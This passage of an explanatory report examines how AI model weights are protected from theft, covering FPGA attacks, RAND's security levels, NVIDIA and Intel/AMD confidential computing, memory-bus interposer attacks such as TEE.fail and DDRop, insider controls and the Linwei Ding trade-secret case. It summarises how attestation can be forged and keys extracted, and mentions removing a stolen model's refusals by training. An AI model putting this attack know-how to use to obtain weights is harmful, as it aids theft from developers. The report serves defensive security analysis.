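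### AI is making reverse engineering cheaper

Some of the clearest evidence on software comes from video games. According to a hobbyist community, decompilation, which means rebuilding readable source code from a finished program, used to be "brutally difficult". *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now does it with little trouble. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that AI coding models have made it much easier to reverse-engineer games and adapt them to other machines.

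The closure of a large decompilation site is weaker evidence than those headlines suggest. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), the site blamed AI for damaging the community around the work, which doesn't show that AI made the work too easy.

In November 2026, *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) also provided evidence for hardware, on small designs. AI models turned netlists without names into readable descriptions of the circuits, succeeding for 17 of 21 pairings of a model and a design. The median cost was less than a dollar with a low-cost model. Software proved that each recovered description behaved exactly like the original netlist. The final version of the method recovered designs of up to 4,909 gates, although an earlier version once handled one with 20,794.

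In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent took under ten minutes to recover the logic of a small accelerator, with about 1,900 gates, from its layout. The agent's version matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. They point out that a plain copy of the netlist would have passed the same test, so the result doesn't show that the agent understood the design.

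Both studies also tested obfuscation, which rearranges a circuit without changing what it does, and neither found that it clearly hindered the AI. This is bad news for FPGA owners, because obfuscation was one of the few defences the discoverers of Starbleed could suggest for chips already in use.

Neither study started from an FPGA bitstream or attacked a protected commercial chip, and commercial designs can be far larger. Still, the work left for an attacker after decryption appears to be shrinking, so FPGA owners can rely on it less than they once could.

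### Stolen weights need a computer, not an explanation

A thief can run a stolen model without understanding what its weights mean. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things the thief needs, the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For comparison, it cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

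Running a stolen trillion-weight model takes several expensive accelerators, whereas a cloned bitstream needs only one FPGA. That expense may stop a hobbyist, but it is a small obstacle for a company or a state. A thief can also change the model without understanding it, for example by training away its refusals, but to change a stolen circuit they first have to find the right part of it.

Neither theft can be undone. An FPGA design's owner can protect the next version with a new key or a better chip, and a model's owner can train a new model, but the thief keeps the old copy. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably by 2024.

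An owner may find the theft of a model harder to discover than the theft of an FPGA's configuration. Someone who uses a stolen configuration to clone a product usually has to sell the clones to make money, so the original maker can buy one and examine it. A state or a company could run a stolen model privately for years. The model will lose commercial value as better ones appear, but it will remain just as capable of causing harm.

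### Where the FPGA attacks fit in RAND's framework

RAND's framework lists 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. It also sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. For each class it defines a security level, and it suggests measures for reaching that level:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
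| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The published FPGA attacks fall under about six of the 38 vectors. Power analysis is a side-channel attack. Laser probing and the voltage attack that freezes a chip belong under "penetration of physical hardware security". Starbleed and JustSTART exploited weaknesses in encryption and authentication, while the 2022 attacks on UltraScale chips depended on incorrect configuration. Thrangrycat involved flawed code in a system that controls access. The disputed ProASIC3 finding would fall under intentional backdoors if the researchers who reported it were right.

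An attack can matter in this framework even if it doesn't reveal any weights. For example, Thrangrycat and JustSTART let an attacker run an altered configuration, which could be one step towards stealing the weights on a server that relied on the affected chip.

The other vectors include bribery, stolen passwords, malicious software updates and armed break-ins. RAND stresses that strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Even a chip that resisted every published FPGA attack wouldn't block most of the vectors on the list.

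RAND suggests that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill to break hardware protection. Older FPGAs did not require such an organisation, since university researchers broke several of them, sometimes with cheap equipment, and published their methods. But the researchers already had the chips, and RAND treats getting into the building as a separate problem. An insider may have access to the chips but no laboratory. A capable state can obtain both, possibly by recruiting an insider.

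The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about side-channel attacks and the most capable attackers, both of which matter here. Some thought measures at the third level would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The framework is useful for identifying possible attacks, but not for determining how likely the hardware attacks are to succeed.

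### Which differences favour the thief

The developer has the advantage until a thief gets a copy of the weights, because it controls the building, can limit who touches the machines, and is protecting files too large to steal through a slow leak. Most attackers in published FPGA research faced none of these obstacles, so that research probably overstates how easily an outsider could extract a key from a working AI server. It better indicates what an insider or a state could do after gaining access to the hardware.

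Once the weights have been copied, the thief has the advantage. The key that decrypts them is as small as an FPGA's, the thief can use the weights without interpreting them, and the owner may never learn that someone else is running them. A developer can therefore tolerate fewer failures than an FPGA maker, since a single stolen key could expose a model that was very expensive to train.

| Point of comparison | FPGA configuration | Model weights | Who gains in the case of weights |
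|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the device | Usually the product's owner, who may be the attacker | The developer or its cloud provider, or a customer with an on-premises copy | Defender, except on a customer's premises |
| The secret and its size | A bitstream of 53.5 million bits on one Kintex-7, with a 256-bit key | 8 × 10¹² bits for a trillion one-byte weights, with a 256-bit key | Defender, until the thief has the encrypted file |
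| When it is unencrypted | From start-up until the power goes off | Whenever the model is in use, with constant movement between memory and processor | Thief, if repeated measurements help |
| How many devices hold it | Often every unit sold, all with the same key | Several accelerators for each running copy, plus backups and leftover files | Defender, if it tracks every copy |
| What the thief must do next | Load it into a similar chip to clone it, or spend days to months understanding it | Find enough accelerators to run it | Thief |
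| Whether the loss can be undone | No, though a cloned product may be visible on the market | No, and the thief can use the model in private | Thief |

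## How are weights protected inside AI accelerators today, and what has been broken?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can keep model weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, but the GPU must decrypt them to use them. The protection also depends on the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from both companies' processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. They then ran AI software without protection on a computer that passed NVIDIA's check for protected GPUs. They did not read weights from a GPU's memory. Other researchers have extracted parts of neural networks directly from AI chips, but those networks were far smaller than frontier models.

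### How encrypted weights reach a GPU

A cloud server runs each customer's software in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines, and whoever controls it can normally read their memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, a kind of TEE in which the processor encrypts the data it writes to memory. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

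Two NVIDIA white papers describe how this works: Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. If the model's owner also runs a server that holds the decryption key, the weights would take this route:

1. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. Its firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall against the rest of the server.
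2. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, running inside it, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU.
3. The GPU signs an attestation report about its hardware and firmware. The report includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. A verifier, such as NVIDIA's online service, checks the signature and compares the report with known good values.
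5. The owner's server checks that result and a separate attestation of the virtual machine. If it accepts both, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key, and puts them in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer.
7. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it into its own memory and starts computing.

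The GPU's signature ultimately depends on an identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each chip. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of this key during manufacturing.

The connection between the processor and the GPU is well protected. It uses AES-GCM with a value that changes for every message, so the same data looks different each time it crosses. The receiver keeps its own count of messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone sends it again. This encryption blocks an attack that researchers had already used. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring traffic on the memory and GPU connections before they were encrypted.

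The weights are unencrypted inside the main processor while the virtual machine handles them, and inside the GPU while the model is loaded. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. The firewall and the sealed package protect the data in that memory.

Model weights can be encrypted on their way to an H100 GPU, but the copy the GPU is using is not. NVIDIA's marketing can give a different impression. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a voice-AI product as keeping model weights "encrypted throughout active inference", meaning while the model is running.

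### What depends on the main processor

A GPU can't provide this protection alone. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full authority to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore undermines the GPU's protection too, even if the GPU has no flaw.

The researchers had trouble finding out how the GPU's own part works because NVIDIA publishes only an overview and most of the relevant software is closed. They had to infer the roles of the chip's security processors from patents and from the messages between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. NVIDIA staff said in a talk that one of these processors handles attestation, but the company's patents describe a different one doing it. Altera's FPGA encryption was broken even though its design was secret, and NVIDIA's secrecy makes it harder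 for customers to judge what they are buying.

Confidential computing slows GPUs modestly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI, cites reported overheads of 4 to 8 percent on the H100 under specific workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures the overhead on a newer server with eight GPUs. Like most performance studies, it assumes the protection works without testing it.

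### From Hopper to Rubin

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. In 2023, Nertney wrote that any request or response entering or leaving an H100 had to be encrypted. But according to the 2025 paper, when one virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs together, the NVLink traffic between them stays unencrypted. While a model is in use, that traffic is mainly intermediate results, but some training methods also send weights between GPUs.

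Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. With a compatible processor, it can also encrypt data directly on the connection to the GPU, without a bounce buffer. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell also encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not claim this in their description of Blackwell's security, so customers who need memory encryption should not assume Blackwell has it.

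Rubin, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, or connection, across its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA makes those processors, called Vera, and lists them as supporting confidential computing. It lists no such support for their predecessor, Grace, which it used in earlier rack-scale machines. Rubin's owners therefore now depend on NVIDIA to protect both the processors and the GPUs.

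The weights are still readable inside each GPU while it computes.

### What NVIDIA's threat model leaves out

NVIDIA aims for Hopper and Blackwell to withstand software attacks, attempts to load outdated software or replay old data, and "basic physical attacks". It does not aim to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service. Gu and colleagues say the excluded physical attacks include opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or high-bandwidth memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. AMD makes a similar exclusion for its older FPGAs.

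The basic attacks that NVIDIA aims to withstand include interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into a connection to record or alter the traffic. NVIDIA's stated goal is that interposers on the GPU connection and on the server's DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA can protect the GPU connection itself, but for the server's memory it relies on "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Intel and AMD do not promise to withstand interposers there, and TEE.fail exploited this gap.

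### TEE.fail: keys from the memory bus

Server memory comes on removable modules, so someone can fit an interposer between a module and its slot. Earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 on DDR5, the current type of server memory, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator would have.

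Although the interposer recorded only encrypted data, the researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With that key, they could sign a false attestation for any computer, and a verifier would accept it as coming from genuine Intel hardware. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a defence against software that tries to read encrypted memory, but it does not apply to a device on the memory bus.

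The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came weeks after two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Both targeted DDR4, the older type of memory. WireTap recorded encrypted traffic, as TEE.fail did, while Battering RAM made several memory addresses refer to the same physical location.

### Why the encryption leaked

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory in a deterministic way, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. In simplified form, the encrypted value C depends on the secret key K, the memory address a and the data d:

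C = E(K, a, d)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt it but can see that it has repeated.

That is enough when a memory location can hold only a few possible values. Suppose there are 16. An observer who learns which encrypted value stands for which original can read everything written there without finding K. Each write reveals four bits, so 64 writes reveal 256 bits, the length of a typical secret key. Programs often handle secret keys in small pieces like this.

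Weights are much harder to read this way. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so each block would hold 16 one-byte weights, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, too many for anyone to build a dictionary of them. The practical danger is again that an attacker steals the keys.

The standard remedy is to add a number n that changes with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, d)

Identical data then encrypts to a different value each time. If the processor also checks the number, it can detect replay, in which an attacker replaces new encrypted data with an older copy. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, Client SGX, had both protections.

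Intel dropped them on servers because they limit how much memory a processor can protect. Chuang and colleagues report that the change raised the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. If the stronger method stored an 8-byte number and a 16-byte check value for each 64-byte piece of memory, the extra data would take up 24/64, or 37.5 percent, as much space as the data it protects. The processor would also have to guard the numbers against replay. Some designs need less space, but they still add work to every memory access.

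The encryption circuit is fixed in the processor, and Intel told the researchers that an update to the processor's internal code could not change it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

### What this did to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking the GPU or extracting its identity key. When they paired it with a forged Intel attestation, two applications accepted an environment that had no TEE protection. The applications were a tool for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both running on dstack, a system for deploying software in Intel's TEEs.

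This undermines the fifth step of the route described above. A server that releases its decryption key based on these attestations could send the key to a machine with no protection. The researchers showed that the attestations can be false, but they did not try this with a real model's weights.

Part of the problem is that a valid GPU report doesn't by itself establish which computer the GPU is in. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a similar weakness in the connections that carry attestations. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker could silently redirect such a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The flaw affected products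 including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A server that sends decryption keys over such a connection could face the same problem.

### Newer attacks on the main processor

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploited the missing protection against replay. The researchers' interposer drops some writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads the old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX, and they could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

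TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. DDRop is a small circuit board that works at full speed and takes minutes to install.

Another attack from that month needs no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can redirect the memory traffic of the security processor that sets up AMD's SEV-SNP. The start-up checks pass even though important protections were never put in place. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. A virtual machine loading a model would have the decryption key and at least part of the weights in memory, though XCA's published summary doesn't describe a test on one.

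| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | 2025 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Extracted Intel and AMD keys, forged Intel attestation and reused another computer's GPU attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the hypervisor | Forged Intel attestation and interfered with AMD virtual machines |
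| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the hypervisor only | Read and changed AMD virtual machines' memory and forged their attestation |

### Intel's and AMD's replies

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and added that AMD planned no mitigations.

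Chuang and colleagues accept that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, and relying on it for physical security removes much of the benefit. An AI developer that runs models in its own building loses less, although it depends on its locks and staff as well as its processors.

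The exclusion doesn't cover Mior, because a malicious hypervisor is exactly the attacker that SEV-SNP is supposed to stop.

Some customers are now adding checks on where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that confirm a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or that accept only processors on an approved list. An approved list would make a key stolen from an unlisted processor useless, but it would not help against an attacker working inside the approved facility.

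### Extracting neural networks from AI chips

Confidential computing encrypts data outside the GPU, so it does not remove physical traces of the computation inside, such as electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have measured these emissions to attack small AI chips. BarraCUDA recovered weights from image-recognition networks running on NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. TPUXtract targeted Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running small models. It recovered the network's architecture, such as the type and size of each layer, but not its weights.

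Neither chip resembles the accelerators in a frontier data centre, which run many more calculations at once and hold far larger models. *Kraken* (2026) comes somewhat closer to those conditions, with more efficient attacks on neural networks running on GPUs. It also includes the first proof of concept for attacking language models from a distance, using an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card. The test showed that the card leaks information that can be picked up at a distance, but this falls far short of recovering a language model's weights.

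*Kraken* itself acknowledges that models with billions or trillions of weights are hard to extract. It points out an exception for companies that adapt a public model with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a typical LoRA might add two strips of 4,096 by 8:

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536

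That is about 0.4 percent of the original number. A thief who already has the public model needs to steal only the additions. Frontier developers normally keep the original weights secret too, so a thief would have to steal those as well.

There is little evidence on whether protected GPUs keep the weights of large models secret. *When Agents Handle Secrets* reports that nobody has systematically studied side channels inside TEEs that are specific to transformers, the design behind most language models. The lack of a published theft is therefore weak evidence of safety. FPGA bitstream encryption also had no published attacks until 2011.

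### Hiding part of an accelerator in programmable logic

Some designers want to protect AI accelerators with an embedded FPGA, a small block of programmable logic within an otherwise fixed chip. The designer leaves an important part of the circuit out of the fixed design and supplies it later as a bitstream. The factory never sees that part, and a stolen or copied chip will not work without it.

In *REDACTOR*, Baddour, Hedayatipour and Rezaei (2025) tried this on an open-source accelerator design for image-recognition networks. They hid four control circuits, one at a time, including the one that manages loading weights. They built each in two versions, with bitstreams of 66 to 1,160 bits. Hiding the weight controller increased the design's area by 30 to 33 percent, power use by about 15 percent and delay by about 25 percent. The increases were much larger for other circuits.

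The researchers then attacked their own designs. They assumed an attacker who has the circuit diagram and a working chip, but not the bitstream. Software searched for a bitstream that would make the diagram behave like the chip, ruling out many wrong ones at once. It recovered seven of the eight bitstreams, each in under two minutes. It found one 79-bit bitstream, out of about 6 × 10²³ possibilities, in 0.08 seconds.

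The eighth attack ran for six hours without success. According to the detailed results from Baddour and colleagues, its target was a circuit controlling the order of calculations. Their conclusion says it was the weight controller, but the detailed results show that the software recovered that controller's bitstream in 99 seconds. The version that withstood the attack also increased the area by 145 percent and doubled the power use. On this evidence, a small embedded FPGA does a poor job of protecting a secret from someone with a working chip. Even a perfect version would hide only the accelerator's design, since the weights are stored elsewhere.

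### Memory protection on a newer FPGA

In a server that runs the model on FPGAs, such as Positron's Atlas, both the bitstream and the memory that holds the weights need encryption.

AMD presented a chip with this feature, the Versal Premium Gen 2, in 2026. It combines programmable logic with conventional processors, and AMD promotes it for robots, data centres and military-grade systems. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its memory-protection options include AES-GCM with counters that block replay, and it has countermeasures against power analysis. Some versions also place the memory inside the chip's package, where there is no slot for an interposer.

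These features address the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop. AMD's threat model for the chip includes attackers who tap the memory wiring, although the company excludes them from the threat model for SEV-SNP on its server processors. AMD evidently thinks the attack can be prevented in products likely to end up in an attacker's hands.

The chip also lets customers choose AES-XTS, the deterministic method that Intel uses on its servers, and using it without counters would leave them with the same weakness. The information so far comes from AMD's own presentation, which ServeTheHome's reporter found short on technical depth. Earlier Xilinx and AMD chips also had defences that looked sound on paper, and outside researchers took several years to find the flaws in some of them.

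## What would hardware protection stop an insider from doing?

Hardware protection can stop an insider from running an unapproved program on the weights or from reading them off a stolen disk. It does little to stop an employee from misusing a program they are allowed to run, because a chip can check a program's signature but not why someone is running it. Developers therefore also need controls such as a second person's approval and a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

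### A technician, an administrator and a researcher

If the server's root of trust is sound, what an insider could steal depends largely on what their job already lets them do. A sound root of trust has no leaked keys and no design flaws, and several of the chips described so far would not meet that condition.

A technician can touch the hardware but has no login. If they steal a disk, they get only encrypted weights. If they install altered firmware, the server fails its checks and never receives the decryption key. They could still attach equipment to a running machine, as in the memory-bus attacks on Intel and AMD processors. To prevent this, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, requires at least two authorised people to be present in the secure rooms at all times and a constant escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance.

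An administrator controls the server's operating system, so on an ordinary server they could copy the weights. Under the SL5 draft, the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the rest of the server can read, and an administrator can't override that. Current products fall short of this because, as described earlier, NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the main processor's TEE. An administrator who also runs the system that hands out keys or the list of approved programs could approve a program of their own. Giving those jobs to different people is safer.

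A researcher is the hardest insider to stop, because their work requires the weights. Fine-tuning changes them, and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, reads them directly. If an approved program can save a copy of the weights, the chip will allow it, even if the researcher plans to give that copy to a competitor. A sound root of trust still limits the researcher to approved programs. It can also support a reliable record of which programs ran, which may help investigators afterwards.

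### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), WCM is for developers whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure that the customers control. The insiders are then the customer's own staff. An OPAQUE executive said that WCM "protects the model from the customer," whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

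The developer signs a set of conditions that the receiving machine must meet. A server called a key broker then checks the machine's attestations before releasing the decryption key, much like the owner's server in the earlier NVIDIA example. In WCM, the attestations also cover a measurement of the running program and a transport key, which protects the broker's reply. The broker sends the decryption key only if everything matches, and encrypts it so that only that program can open it.

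If an administrator alters the program, its measurement changes and the broker refuses to release the key. An administrator who intercepts the broker's reply can't decrypt it. The developer can also withdraw access later, though this doesn't take back a key or weights that someone has already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The public test suite has 91 checks, but it also uses synthetic certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic verification. Pogorelec explains that passing the suite confirms that the code's logic works, but the hardware has to be tested separately on the machine that will run the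 model.

Even on real hardware, the broker would accept an attestation forged with a stolen chip key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. The broker also cannot control what an approved program does with the weights once it has the decryption key.

### Approving every program

Under the SL5 draft, machines with direct access to the most sensitive models may run only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. This rule covers the firmware and the individual operations that the accelerator performs. The draft also bans interactive coding on these machines, so a researcher can't log in and write a short script that copies the weights.

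This would slow research down, so the draft allows untested code to run elsewhere on the developer's internal network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights. According to the draft, AI models will probably write and run many of those experiments.

Checking each operation separately isn't enough, because someone could combine individually approved operations to leak data. The draft warns of these "composition attacks". For example, one operation might copy weights into a results file for debugging, and another might export results files. Each has a legitimate use, but together they could leak the weights.

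The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers could merge many operations into larger units and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. According to the draft, current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks. The draft does not establish whether either remedy is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

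Signing also moves trust to the people who review and sign the code. If a reviewer misses a hidden copying function, the accelerator will run it like any other approved program.

### Requiring a second person

A developer can reduce how much it has to trust any one employee by requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

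The SL5 draft also requires two approvals for sensitive operations, one of them from a "custodian" with the highest clearance if the operation involves weights. It suggests that developers enforce this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key between two people. In a simple version, one person holds a random number R as long as the key K, and the other holds

S = K ⊕ R

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If K begins 1011 and R begins 0110, then S begins 1101. Neither person learns anything about K from their own number, but together they can recover it, because K = S ⊕ R. The machine that combines the two numbers then holds the whole key, so it needs protection as well.

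Two-person approval works best against an insider who has no good reason to ask for access. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights. A thief whose request goes to a random colleague has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching another thief. But if colleagues carelessly approve 5 percent of bad requests, the thief's chance of approval is about 50 times higher. These figures are invented, but careless approval could easily be a bigger problem than conspiracy. A researcher with a real project may not even need to lie, because they can request access honestly and misuse it afterwards.

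### Limiting how fast data can leave

The SL5 draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that contain the models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave, even if nobody notices an attempted theft.

The time needed to copy out a file is

t = S / r

where S is its size in bits and r is the outbound rate in bits per second. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

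| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.0003 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 2.5 years | 2.6 milliseconds |

These times apply only if the thief can use the whole connection. In practice, the thief would have to share it with legitimate traffic or risk being noticed. The draft leaves developers to choose a limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

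The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, as the draft says. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave could send out about 12,500 characters of plain text each second, or roughly 3,000 tokens. That is plenty for a small research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. The draft's network is meant for developing models and using them internally, so it has no public connections. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the task force that wrote the draft, listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at all at this security level.

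Developers can make the outputs smaller. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, combining results, or sending out only an experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

The cap does not apply to transfers on physical media. The draft requires encrypted media for any transfer too large for the network limit. A drive holding a terabyte fits in a pocket, so both the drive and its key need careful control. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which is small enough to send out under any practical speed limit. A competitor could also train an imitation on enough of the model's answers, so the draft lists outputs among the assets to protect.

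### What developers say they protect against

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new security controls. It called the limits "preliminary" and said it expected them eventually to be low enough to make stealing weights without detection very difficult.

In its security standard, the company claimed to withstand "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and anyone working under the influence of a state. The exclusion therefore covers a researcher who works with weights and an administrator of the servers that run them. It is less clear whether it covers the technician, because the definition doesn't specify whether physical access counts.

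The 2025 standard therefore excluded the people best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval still made theft harder for them, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But because of the exclusion, the standard is not evidence that Anthropic could stop them.

Other developers' protections probably varied widely at the time. Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's second security level and moving to the third, which is meant to withstand insiders. She said that some were much further behind, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. This was her informal impression, and none of the companies had published such a rating.

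The SL5 draft aims to give developers the option of reaching the highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. It acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI but says that this doesn't necessarily mean they endorse its contents. Their involvement suggests that, as of 2026, the companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't commit them to building a Weight Enclave.

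### The Google engineer who copied documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole the company's AI secrets without attacking any hardware. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence from his trial in January 2026. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

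Ding founded a technology company in China while still working at Google. Prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to reproduce and improve on Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US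 prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The Justice Department's list of what Ding took doesn't include model weights, so we can't learn much from the case about how well Google protected those. But it does show the limits of hardware protection against someone with legitimate access. The department said Ding "abused his privileged access", and a root of trust wouldn't have stopped him from using that access to open documents. A limit on outbound data designed for weights wouldn't have helped much either. At 3,000 characters of plain text per page, 2,000 pages would come to six megabytes, which takes eight minutes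 to send at 100 kilobits per second.

Controls on the engineer's own computer, such as blocking uploads to personal accounts or alerting security staff to them, would have been more relevant. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the uploads went on for almost a year.

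## Would hardware protection hold against a state?

Hardware protection alone would probably not hold against a state. University researchers have broken many protected chips with equipment that any large state can buy, so developers should assume that a state with the same access could do at least as much. The draft standard for defending against such an attacker requires accelerators with much stronger protection, as well as guarded rooms, radio shielding and vetted staff. Current accelerators do not meet the standard, and experts disagree about whether anyone can meet it by 2028 or 2029.

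### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

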